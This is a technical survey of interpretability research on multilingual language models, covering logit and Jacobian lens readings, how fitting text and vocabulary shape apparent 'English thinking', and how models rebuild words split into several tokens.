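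Wendler and colleagues suggest that the hidden state in Llama 2's middle layers encodes a concept, and that English words lie closest to it because the model saw so much English in training. They don't conclude that the model first translates into English. In those layers, the hidden state is only about a fifth as aligned with the rows of the unembedding matrix as those rows are with one another, so much of it doesn't affect the lens's ranking.

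They also suspect that the tokenizer contributes to the English readings. When the model only had to repeat a word, Chinese appeared as early as English, while in German, French and Russian the English word still came first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. But only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, and Estonian still appeared as early as English in the repetition task. And when the model translated into Chinese, English came first even though every Chinese word had its own token. A shortage of whole-word tokens therefore can't be the only reason for the English readings.

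### Looking for English in ordinary sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) drew the stronger conclusion that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the logit lens showed an English equivalent for each word. While Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" for the nouns, but no English equivalent for "du" or "le".

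Words in free text often have several tokens and several possible translations, so Schut and colleagues used GPT-4o to match them to the lens readings. GPT-4o received the word, its context and a list of English words and word pieces from the lens, and graded the best match from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as English. Under the instructions, part of a phrase counts as a match, so "turned" gets a 5 for the Dutch "bleek", which means "turned out". One of the sample lists includes "van", which is both an English word and the Dutch for "of". Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water", can't count as evidence either way, and Schut and colleagues mark their share separately.

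If the tokenizer caused the English readings, models that split a language's words into more tokens should show more English readings. The table compares the Mandarin results with the average number of tokens per word in a fixed list of Mandarin test words.

| Model | Tokens per Mandarin word | Generated words with an English match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3.52 | 69% |
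| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.80 | 55% |
| Aya-23 35B | 1.47 | 41% |

Gemma and Aya split Mandarin about equally finely, but their match rates differ by 30 percentage points. Training text explains this gap better than the tokenizer does, because Aya was trained on 23 languages and Gemma mainly on English. The tokenizer could still have a smaller effect, since the table covers only four models, which also differ in size and architecture.

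Schut and colleagues' steering experiment doesn't depend on matching tokens. They computed a vector for a topic such as "animal" from sentences in one language and added it to the hidden states while the model wrote in another. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that vectors from all languages would work equally well if the model's concepts were language-neutral. But the concepts may be shared, and the English vectors may be less noisy because the model represents English text more accurately. The topic vectors from different languages were similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.8.

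### Balanced training and other probes

The English readings are weaker in models with more multilingual training. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) added up the lens's probabilities for a word and its synonyms in 13 languages, with a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. When Aya-23 8B translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama 3.1 8B showed mainly English until the last layers. English was still the strongest language in Aya, but in this example it was also the input language.

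The Japanese readings need care because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. For this reason, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) classifies tokens only as English or non-English. Trinley and colleagues used a dataset designed to keep this overlap small, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared several ways of estimating the language of the same hidden state. With the logit lens and the tuned lens, they decoded a few tokens from an intermediate layer and passed them to a language classifier. Another method, which does not use the vocabulary, fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's hidden states at each layer and finds the one that a new state most resembles. On exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English the most probability,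 while the tuned lens and the Gaussians favoured the language of the question.

Both alternatives can bias the reading. Bayazit and colleagues fitted the tuned lens on a balanced mix of 27 languages, but it learns to imitate the model's final output, so it may replace an English reading with one in the language of the answer. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because this would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. The Gaussians model the hidden states that text in each language produces, so they are sensitive to the language of the prompt. As Bayazit and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth to show which method is right.

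*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares the logit lens with activation patching, a causal method that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. When the model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When it translated into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10% until layer 24. Patching mostly placed the start of these changes at the same layers. This supports the view that the model really defaults to English and Latin script in its middle layers, though English was again the source language in these examples.

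### Changing only the fitting text

The logit lens uses only the model's own weights, but the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens also depend on the text used to fit them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a Chinese prompt, found English tokens in the intermediate layers, and took them as evidence that the model was computing in English. *Sparse Readout Prism* asks whether a lens fitted on Chinese text would give the same result.

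They fitted Jacobian lenses separately on 100 English and 100 Chinese web texts, and applied both to the same hidden states. One Chinese prompt says that the capital of China is Beijing and asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the top token is "London" with the English lens and 伦敦 ("London") with the Chinese one. To see how much a lens varies with the sample of texts, they also fitted two lenses per language on Ministral-3-8B, using separate sets of texts.

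The table shows how often the two lenses had different top tokens on 80 prompts (90 for the comparison with German). The tests covered layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 of Ministral and layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 of Qwen.

| Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral, two English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
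| Ministral, two Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |

At layer 22 of Ministral, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on every prompt, while lenses for the same language disagreed on at most 10%. A second English–Chinese pair gave nearly the same figures. The result also holds for English and German, which share a script, so it doesn't depend on comparing two writing systems. Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 changed the disagreement on Qwen by at most seven percentage points.

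Two lenses based on ridge regression, a method related to the tuned lens, disagreed on up to 94% of prompts when one used English text and the other Chinese. The type of lens matters too. A Jacobian lens and a ridge lens disagreed on 92% of prompts at layer 21 of Qwen, even though both used English text.

The two lenses can give different top tokens in the same language, so the team recorded which script appeared most often across the tested layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This was less common with 300 texts per lens. Gurnee and colleagues' standard recipe uses about a thousand, so the effect on the apparent language may be smaller there.

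### Splitting a token's score into shared features

"London" and 伦敦 mean the same thing but have separate rows in the unembedding matrix. To find what such rows have in common, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves instead of on activations. This method, also called Sparse Readout Prism, approximates the row $w_t$ of each token $t$ as the average row $m$ plus a few shared features:

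$$w_t = m + \sum_j a_{tj}\, g_j + r_t$$

Here $g_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_{tj}$ is the amount of that direction in token $t$'s row, and $r_t$ is the part of the row the features don't capture. In the larger dictionaries, each row uses at most 256 features out of tens of thousands.

A lens turns a hidden state into a vector $s$ and takes its dot product with each row. The same split therefore applies to the scores. For the difference between tokens $A$ and $B$, the average row cancels:

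$$(w_A - w_B)\cdot s = \sum_j (a_{Aj} - a_{Bj})\,(g_j \cdot s) + (r_A - r_B)\cdot s$$

Each term of the sum except the last is one feature's contribution in logits, and the last is the residual. The method splits the lens's reading into these terms without changing the reading itself.

The team's main example is the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The feature contributions add up to 20.43, leaving a residual of −0.06. The leading features concern software defects, with top tokens such as "defect", "flaw" and "crash". After "The child watched a tiny crawling", "bug" leads "error" by 7.7 logits, mainly because of features for insects. The feature contributions add up to 6.2 logits, leaving about 1.4 unexplained. The row for "bug" and the amounts $a_{tj}$ are the same in both prompts, but $g_j \cdot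 s$, the match between each feature and the state, changes.

The split also separates meaning from spelling. When the team ranked rows by how closely they align with the difference between "bug" and "insect", the top rows were "␣Bug", "bug", "Bug", "␣bugs" and "␣BUG", which shows the familiar confound of spelling variants. The dictionary has separate features for much of this variation, such as one for single capital letters after a space. Of 99 feature labels the team checked in its figures, 14 described capitals, spaces, word pieces or punctuation.

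A fragment's row can also carry meaning. In one Ministral example, the lens's top token is "einf" at one layer and "straightforward" at a later one. Both draw on features for simplicity, and "einf" is the start of "einfach", German for "simple". A reader who saw only "einf" might have dismissed it as noise.

To test whether the features track word senses more generally, the team picked eight features for each sense of 20 ambiguous words. In Qwen3.5-2B, they used these features to identify the right sense in new sentences with 90% balanced accuracy, compared with 41% when they shuffled the sense labels before choosing the features.

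### What the two lenses share

An invented example shows how two lenses can rank different tokens first even when the same feature supplies most of both top scores. Suppose the row for "London" is three times a London feature plus a Latin-script feature, and the row for 伦敦 is three times the same London feature plus a Chinese-script feature. If the English lens's vector has dot products of 4, 1 and 0 with the London, Latin-script and Chinese-script features, "London" scores 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and 伦敦 scores 3 × 4 + 0 = 12. If the Chinese lens's vector has dot products of 4, 0 and 1, "London" scores 12 and 伦敦 scores 13. The top token changes language, but the London feature contributes 12 of its 13 logits under both lenses.

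For the real prompt about the UK's capital, the same feature contributes most to "London" with the English lens and to 伦敦 with the Chinese lens. The dominant feature is the one that contributes most to the top token's score. The English and Chinese lenses had the same dominant feature on 26% of prompts at layer 21 of Qwen, and on 70 to 75% at the later layers. On Ministral, the figure was about 44% at layer 22 and between 66% and 78% after that. For the English and German lenses, it reached 81% at layer 26 of Qwen.

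These percentages include prompts where the top tokens were also the same. When the top tokens differed, the dominant feature matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60 to 61% on Ministral. In the Qwen cases, the full sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, and 0.44 without the dominant features, so the overlap extends beyond one feature. Pairs of different concepts from the same kind of task had a similarity below 0.10, so the match isn't just due to features that most tokens share.

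However, the fitting text affects more than the choice between translations. Across all prompts, the similarity was about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, but 0.98 to 0.99 between lenses fitted on the same language. At the earliest layer tested on each model, the English and Chinese lenses usually had different dominant features.

### How accurate the breakdown is

The team checked 8,009 logit differences across six models, counting a reconstruction as successful if it favoured the right token and its error was less than half the true difference. The method succeeded in 72 to 81% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 58 to 67% for the best simpler method on each. The median error was 10% of the true difference.

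The method is least reliable when two tokens are nearly tied. In the group with the smallest differences, 23% of reconstructions succeeded, compared with 97% in the group with the largest. The average error was about 0.7 logits in every group, enough to erase most of the one-logit lead in the London example.

A harder test replaced the whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction. The top token stayed the same on about 90% of hidden states for Ministral and on 85 to 90% for Qwen3.5-9B, depending on the dictionary. For Gemma-4-E2B, it stayed the same on only 33%, even though the reconstruction captured 83% of the variance in the rows. A smaller dictionary captured less variance (71%) but kept the top token on 62% of states. A close fit to the rows therefore doesn't guarantee correct rankings, and feature breakdowns for Gemma-4-E2B deserve little trust.

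The dictionary may also favour English rows over Chinese ones. The team learned it separately from the lenses, but used English passages to decide which rows to sample more often in training and which logits to preserve. The accuracy figures are not split by language, so they don't show how large any such bias is.

### Vocabulary or fitting text?

In the lens comparisons on Ministral and Qwen, both lenses use the same model, hidden states and vocabulary. Only the fitting text differs, so it must cause the disagreement. The vocabulary affects how the disagreement appears, because "London" and 伦敦 have separate rows and a small change in the lens can decide which comes first. When the dominant feature matches, a list of features might look much the same for both lenses.

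Leading spaces may add to the count. The team compared Ministral's top tokens by their identity in the vocabulary, so "London" and "␣London" would count as different. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and a lens fitted on Chinese text might rank tokens without leading spaces higher. This doesn't affect the script count on Qwen, since both variants are in Latin script.

Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues both used the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted to text, so fitting text can't explain their results. Their English readings could come from the model itself, from decoding intermediate states in the wrong coordinates, or from a vocabulary with more whole words for English. The Estonian and Mandarin results suggest that the vocabulary is not the main cause, but neither study varied the vocabulary alone. The same uncertainty applies to the romanized fragments that Gurgurov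 and colleagues found in late layers.

Chinese-LLaMA-2, which Trinley and colleagues also tested, comes closer to such an experiment. It is Llama 2 with about 20,000 tokens added to the vocabulary and further training on large amounts of Chinese text. In English-to-Chinese translation, the logit lens shows mostly Chinese across the model's layers, whereas it shows English in Llama 3.1. The shift could come from the new tokens, the extra training or both. Giving the same extra training to a copy of Llama 2 with its original vocabulary would help separate the two.

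## Split words: how models rebuild a word from its fragments

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into n|ort|he|astern. None of the four fragments means "north" or "east", yet the model handles such words without obvious trouble, so it must combine the fragments somewhere. This process is called detokenization, and the GPT-2 feature that fires on the "ole" of "Carole" showed one result of it. If models generally work on whole words after the first few layers, that is a good reason to describe their features by words instead of tokens. But nearly all the evidence comes from words in the model's input, and a top-token list describes a feature's effect on the output.

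### Words and shuffled fragments

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model distinguishes real words from fragments that don't form a word. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping each token in its usual place so that "ing" still came last. They ran the words and nonwords through Llama 2 7B, then classified each as word or nonword by comparing the hidden state at its last token with the four nearest labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

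The classifier might only have detected that the tokens of a real word often occur together. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the second-last token of longer words, where the tokens so far also often occur together but the word is incomplete. Accuracy reached only 61%, so the signal seems to depend largely on the word being complete. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the second-last token of a three-token word has one fragment before it and the last token has two. The classifier also mistook the rare word "Unitarianism" for a nonword and the invented "nonwith" for a word.

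### Reading the word from its last fragment

A model could distinguish words from nonwords without identifying which word it has read. To test for this, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words into fragments, for example "cats" into ca|ts, and placed each after 100 tokens of its original context. They checked whether the hidden state at the last fragment was closest to the input embedding of the unsplit word. This is the logit lens with the input embeddings in place of $W_U$, so it shows which word the model has just read rather than which token comes next. The method identified the right word more than 80% of the time at the best layer, and it identified 93.2% of the words in at least one layer. When a typo caused the split, it identified 66% of the words in at least one layer.

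A word that the tokenizer always splits has no vector of its own to compare with. For these words, the team used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model express it in text. In the second prompt, the team asked the model to repeat a word twice, with the last fragment's hidden state in place of the word. With states from the best layers, the model wrote out the whole word, fragment by fragment, in 64% of cases. It succeeded with at least one layer for 77.4% of the words.

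The other 22.6% of words never came out correctly at any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their term for the words it recognizes beyond its vocabulary. But the model may also hold some of them in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out. The 77.4% includes every word that came out correctly at least once, with one attempt per layer. The model is unlikely to write out the right word by chance, but the share of words readable at any single layer could be lower.

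Feucht and colleagues looked instead for what disappears when a model combines fragments. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy fell sharply at the last token of a split word or a name, but not at other tokens. They call this "erasure", though some of the information must remain, because Kaplan and colleagues got Llama 2 to write out all the fragments from a single last-token state. Perhaps the model stores the spelling as part of the word's identity, in a form the probes can't read.

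The erasure effect isn't yet a good way to list the words a model knows. Feucht and colleagues turned it into a score and searched 500 Wikipedia articles for token sequences that lose their token information together. For Llama 2, they found about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were split words or names, but the search found less than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, and more of its sequences were longer phrases or pieces of code.

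### A score for how well a split word is rebuilt

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared the same word with and without a split. They define a split's canonicity as a cosine similarity:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h_{\text{split}},\, h_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ and $h_{\text{whole}}$ are the residual streams after the second-to-last layer, at the last fragment and at the unsplit token respectively. A value near 1 means the model ends up in almost the same state whether or not the word is split.

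Canonicity also predicts whether the model's top next token stays the same when a word is split. Llama 2 7B's top next token matched the one for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that the measure is limited, because a model might represent a split word adequately in some other form and still score low.

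Where a word is split can change what the model predicts next. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into ad|vanced, Llama 2's predictions were almost the same as for the whole word and included "technology". When they split it into advance|d, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

This mistake may come from the training data. The tokenizer encodes "advanced" as one token, so the model would not normally have seen the word spelled as "␣advance" followed by a separate "d". The one-layer model with the base64 features had learned a similar rule, that a lone digit is not followed by another digit. "Ad" followed by "vanced" is just as unusual, but few other words contain "vanced", so the model has no obvious alternative to "advanced".

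### What attention and the feed-forward network contribute

To find out which parts of the model rebuild a word, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with unsuccessful ones that share a fragment. Some pairs share the last fragment. Llama 2 rebuilds "poor" from po|or (canonicity 0.91) but does badly with "error" from err|or (0.48). Both words have the same vector for "or" at the second position, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first position. Other pairs share the first fragment, as in fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51). In these pairs, attention has much the same information to bring over, and the difference lies in how the model combines it with the second fragment.

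They then copied the output of single components from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. For example, they ran the model on err|or but replaced the attention output at "or" in layer 1 with the one from po|or. (They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second.) If that output matters, the final state should resemble "poor". Without the replacement, such states had a similarity of about 0.43 to the other word, compared with 0.95 in the successful run. The next table shows how much of this gap each replacement closed, averaged over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

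| Pairs | Attention output, layer 1 | Feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|
| Same last fragment (poor, error) | 53% | 28% at most, in layer 2 |
| Same first fragment (folder, food) | 1% | 53%, in layer 1 |

Attention thus carries a signal about the first fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the fragment already there. Most of the attention effect comes from three heads. Attention also carries signals like this between ordinary words, but much less. When Busigin and Pinter made the same kind of replacement between phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

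The replacement changes predictions as well as similarity scores. With the attention output from splits like po|or, the model's top next token matched the other word's in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. An attention output from an unrelated word had almost no effect (3.9%). The successful splits themselves reached 60.4%, so one component accounts for a good part of the process but not all.

Kaplan and colleagues also assign the final step to the feed-forward networks, but describe it as retrieving a stored word. They split words before a suffix, as in eat|ing, and looked for feed-forward outputs that the lens decoded as the whole word. Removing these outputs, in about 5% of the layers, reduced the share of words found from 85% to 18%. They then split country names and asked the model for the capital. The model was right 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% after they removed random outputs,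 and 41% after they removed the outputs that the lens decoded as the country's name.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the model doesn't look words up as separate entries. When they scaled the layer-1 feed-forward output from zero to full strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This result doesn't rule out stored words, because a network could add a stored vector at partial strength. Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft" and suggest that one word may be stored in several layers, so the two accounts differ less than the labels "retrieval" and "composition" imply.

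### The same vocabulary, at different depths

Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in all twelve models they tested, from eight model families. The number of layers this takes varies by model. For six of these models, the table gives the first layer at which copying across the last fragment's state closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Tokenizer | Number of layers | Word in two fragments | Word in four fragments |
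|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| OPT 6.7B | GPT-2's | 32 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | its own | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | its own | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B | its own | 30 | 5 | 17 |

GPT-J, OPT and GPT-2 XL use the same tokenizer, but GPT-J rebuilds split words by layer 1 and OPT takes until layer 10. Position encoding is the only property Busigin and Pinter compared that matches this difference. GPT-J, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, while OPT and GPT-2 learn a vector for each absolute position. A possible but untested explanation is that attention in OPT and GPT-2 must first compute which token came just before.

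The depth at which a model rebuilds a word affects how to label its features. A layer 5 feature that fires on the last fragment of a word probably responds to the whole word in Llama 2, but in GPT-2 XL it may still respond to the fragment. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found traces of this rebuilding in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, but in GPT-2 XL the first two layers together close only 2.3% of the gap.

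All these words are English and have their own token, because measuring canonicity requires an unsplit version for comparison. Words that the tokenizer always splits matter most for top-token lists, and the Patchscopes results are more direct evidence about them.

### Do the successful cuts follow morphemes?

If models rebuilt words from morphemes, a cut between stem and suffix should do less harm than a cut through the stem. Busigin and Pinter list five entries whose best and worst cuts differ greatly in Llama 2.

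| Entry | Best cut comes after | Canonicity | Worst cut comes after | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh | 0.96 | show | 0.29 |
| cried | c | 0.92 | cr | 0.29 |
| median | med | 0.92 | media | 0.26 |
| gender | g | 0.98 | ge | 0.36 |
| corpor | cor | 0.95 | corpo | 0.33 |

Rebuilding "shown" fails when the word is split as show|n, which separates the stem from the suffix, but works when it is split as sh|own, which breaks the stem. "Advanced" follows the same pattern, and so does the pair from the patching experiment, since err|or separates "err" from the noun ending "-or", while "poor" has no morpheme boundary to split at.

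In all five entries, and in "advanced", the better cut comes earlier and leaves a longer ending. A long ending such as "vanced" fits few other words, while a single "n" could begin thousands. After show|n, the model predicted "ights", as if it were writing "nights". The length of the ending may therefore matter more than the morpheme boundary, but these are extreme cases, and longer endings may not help in general.

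Cuts at morpheme boundaries don't always fail. Words that Kaplan and colleagues split before "-ing", "-ion" and "-est" had a retrieval rate of 85%. A fairer test would compare cuts at morpheme boundaries with other cuts that leave endings of the same length. Busigin and Pinter's pool of splits should contain enough examples for this test, but they don't report it.

The last entry in the table complicates the idea that models rebuild *words*. "Corpor" is a token but not an English word, and the model normally continues it with "ate" or "ation". Llama 2 still rebuilds it from cor|por almost perfectly. High canonicity therefore shows that a model has recovered a vocabulary entry, which may itself be a fragment.

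### From single characters

Splitting an entire text into characters is a harder test. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reported that instruction-tuned models handle English prompts split at random or into single characters surprisingly well without retraining. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the hidden states. They applied the logit lens at every character and counted how many of the prompt's normal tokens appeared among the top five tokens at least once.

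At the best layer, the share ranged from 57.7% to 96.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark. A stricter count, which accepted a token only at its own characters, gave slightly lower scores and the same pattern across layers. The share doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B recovered almost the same share of tokens (59.4% and 57.7%), but Qwen lost 9.1 points of accuracy and Llama lost 33.4.

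To test whether the models use the recovered tokens, Yang and colleagues removed them. If $w_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$, scaled to length one, this step removes its direction from a hidden state $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot w_t)\,w_t$$

Yang and colleagues applied the removal at the characters that spell the token, from a chosen layer to the last one. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in an early layer and hardly changed when they started late. In Qwen and Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, so they conclude that this quarter matters most. But starting earlier also applies the removal in more layers, which could explain part of the difference. A comparison with removing random directions would help separate the two explanations.

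Blocking attention between the characters of one token in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores, which is consistent with attention collecting the pieces. The method reads hidden states through $W_U$ and finds words the model has just processed, so the ambiguity about "␣Carol" applies to these readings too.

### Other languages

Models handle unusual splits less well in languages other than English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six benchmarks. They drew splits uniformly at random from all the ways to write a text in the model's vocabulary. The table shows the average loss relative to the normal tokenization.

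| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 21% |

Languages that the tokenizer already splits into small pieces lost more. Within English, too, models were more likely to get a question wrong after a random split if it had more tokens per word. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main comparison, including Tamil and Bengali, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into characters. The averages therefore exclude some of the languages where a model has the most rebuilding to do.

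A model can lose points on these tests for reasons other than failing to rebuild words. Still, fine-tuning on unusual splits of English text alone made the models more robust in other languages, which suggests that part of the skill they learn does not depend on the language.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used Patchscopes to study this process in several languages and found that models often assemble a word in stages. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into L|ay|la. The model could repeat "Lay" from the state at "ay" in the first layer, but it could not repeat the whole name from the state at "la" until the fifth. "Lay" is not a morpheme of "Layla", so the inner lexicon seems to include arbitrary beginnings of words. Alternatively, the state at "ay" may only record the two tokens read so far, which would be enough for the model to repeat them.

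### A model that reads words still writes tokens

The word-level states in these experiments mostly appear in early and middle layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that a model first combines tokens into words and names, then builds features of the text, and turns these into next-token predictions only in the second half of its layers. The last layer can only score entries in the vocabulary, even when earlier layers have represented a whole word.

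Some neurons near the output seem to specialize in this conversion. Feucht and colleagues mention one kind that fires on the fragment "st" and promotes "rag", which helps the model write "straggler". Such a neuron's list is correct to show "rag" at the top, because the model has to write "rag" after "st", but a reader may think of cloth. Replacing "rag" with "straggler" would make the neuron's purpose clearer but describe its direct effect less accurately.

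Word-level and token-level information can also reach the output in parallel. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied how models copy text from earlier in a prompt. Some attention heads raise the probability of the next token to be copied. Others, which the paper calls concept heads, raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has written the first. For "waxwing", split into w|ax|wing, a concept head promotes "ax" before the model has written "w", so it probably carries information about the whole word.

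Disabling the concept heads of Llama 2 7B made the model worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but it could still copy lists word for word. Disabling the token heads had the opposite effect. The model could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences when asked to copy them. The same model can therefore prepare its output in both words and tokens, and the better unit for describing a component may depend on which one that component handles.

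A model's reading and writing can also fail separately. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes adding tokens to a finished model. In one trial, which retrained the entire embedding matrix, the model could still rank the answers to multiple-choice questions but lost the ability to write coherent multilingual text. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes a similar gap for single tokens. When only the new tokens' embeddings are trained, a model can learn what a token means and yet produce gibberish when it writes the token. Evidence that a model understands a word as a unit is therefore weak evidence that it writes the word as a unit.

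### Giving a split word its own row

Kaplan and colleagues' method for adding whole words to the vocabulary comes closer to testing the output side. For a split word that Llama 2 can repeat through Patchscopes, they find the earliest layer whose hidden state lets the model repeat it. A rotation fitted on the existing tokens then maps that hidden state to a new input embedding and a new row of $W_U$. A short training run adjusts the new entries while the rest of the model stays frozen.

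The average of the vectors of a word's fragments is a poor substitute for the word. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), analogies such as "king − man + woman" worked much better with whole-word vectors than with averaged fragments. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, new vocabulary entries based on averages reduced the model's accuracy on Arabic text from 53.5% to 21.1%, while entries based on hidden states reduced it only to 53.2%.

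The next table shows what the model predicted when the next word in the text was one of the added words. A prediction counts as correct if it is either the new whole-word token or the old first fragment.

| Text | Original model, correct | Expanded model, correct | Of which the whole-word token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 32.2% | 28.4% | 17.1% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 28.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
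| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3% | 41.4% | 40.2% |

When the expanded model predicted correctly, it almost always chose the whole word in Arabic, but in English it chose the old fragment about two times in five. The expansion left the layers that compute the prediction unchanged, so where the expanded model chose the whole word, the original model had preferred a fragment because it had no row for the word.

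This is close to the clean test of the tokenizer that seemed impossible with real models, because the vocabulary changes while the layers stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues measured predictions, not feature lists, but anyone with an SAE for Llama 2 could get the lists by multiplying its decoder directions by the expanded $W_U$. In the invented example, adding "␣wide" and "␣broad" to vocabulary 2 would make the feature's meaning easy to see, because the list would change from "oad" (5), "de" (4), "␣vast" (3) to "␣wide" (6), "␣broad" (5), "oad" (5).

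The added rows come from states in which the model has just read the word, and training then adjusts them for prediction. A high score in the new lists could partly reflect how these rows were made, so one would still need to amplify the feature and check that the model writes the word more often.

Mehta and colleagues tried the approach in 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. It is most needed in languages such as Odia, for which Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens as for English. In several languages with non-Latin scripts, building entries from hidden states gave benchmark scores about 20 points higher than simpler methods did. For languages in Latin script, averaging the fragments worked best, though the analogy results might suggest otherwise.

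Their own extension, FragMend, also adds the partial words that the model assembles on the way, such as "Lay". With a small training corpus, this produced two to three times as many new vocabulary entries as adding only whole words, and Burmese text became up to three times as compact. Many of these entries are fragments, so a vocabulary that makes text shorter won't necessarily make top-token lists easier to read.

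The method did poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, including Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to weaker hidden states, since the model had little training in those languages. If the model has no usable state for a whole word, a new row has nothing reliable to represent, and the fragments may most accurately describe what the model writes.

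## "Black hole" read as "black": concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the lens, lists this first among its limitations. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up in the lens as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black".

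These concepts lack tokens for different reasons. With "photosynthesis", BPE stopped before it had merged all the pieces. Most tokenizers never merge across the space between words, so "black hole" gets no token however common the phrase is. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a vocabulary can contain whole Chinese phrases. For example, Qwen 3.6 27B has a token for 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, commissioned by Anthropic, reports that this token and three like it rank high in the Jacobian lens when the model reads ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that looks like prose. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize puns and rhymes, though these results are preliminary. The reviewer suspects that models have the same concept in English, where the lens can't show it because no single token expresses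 it.

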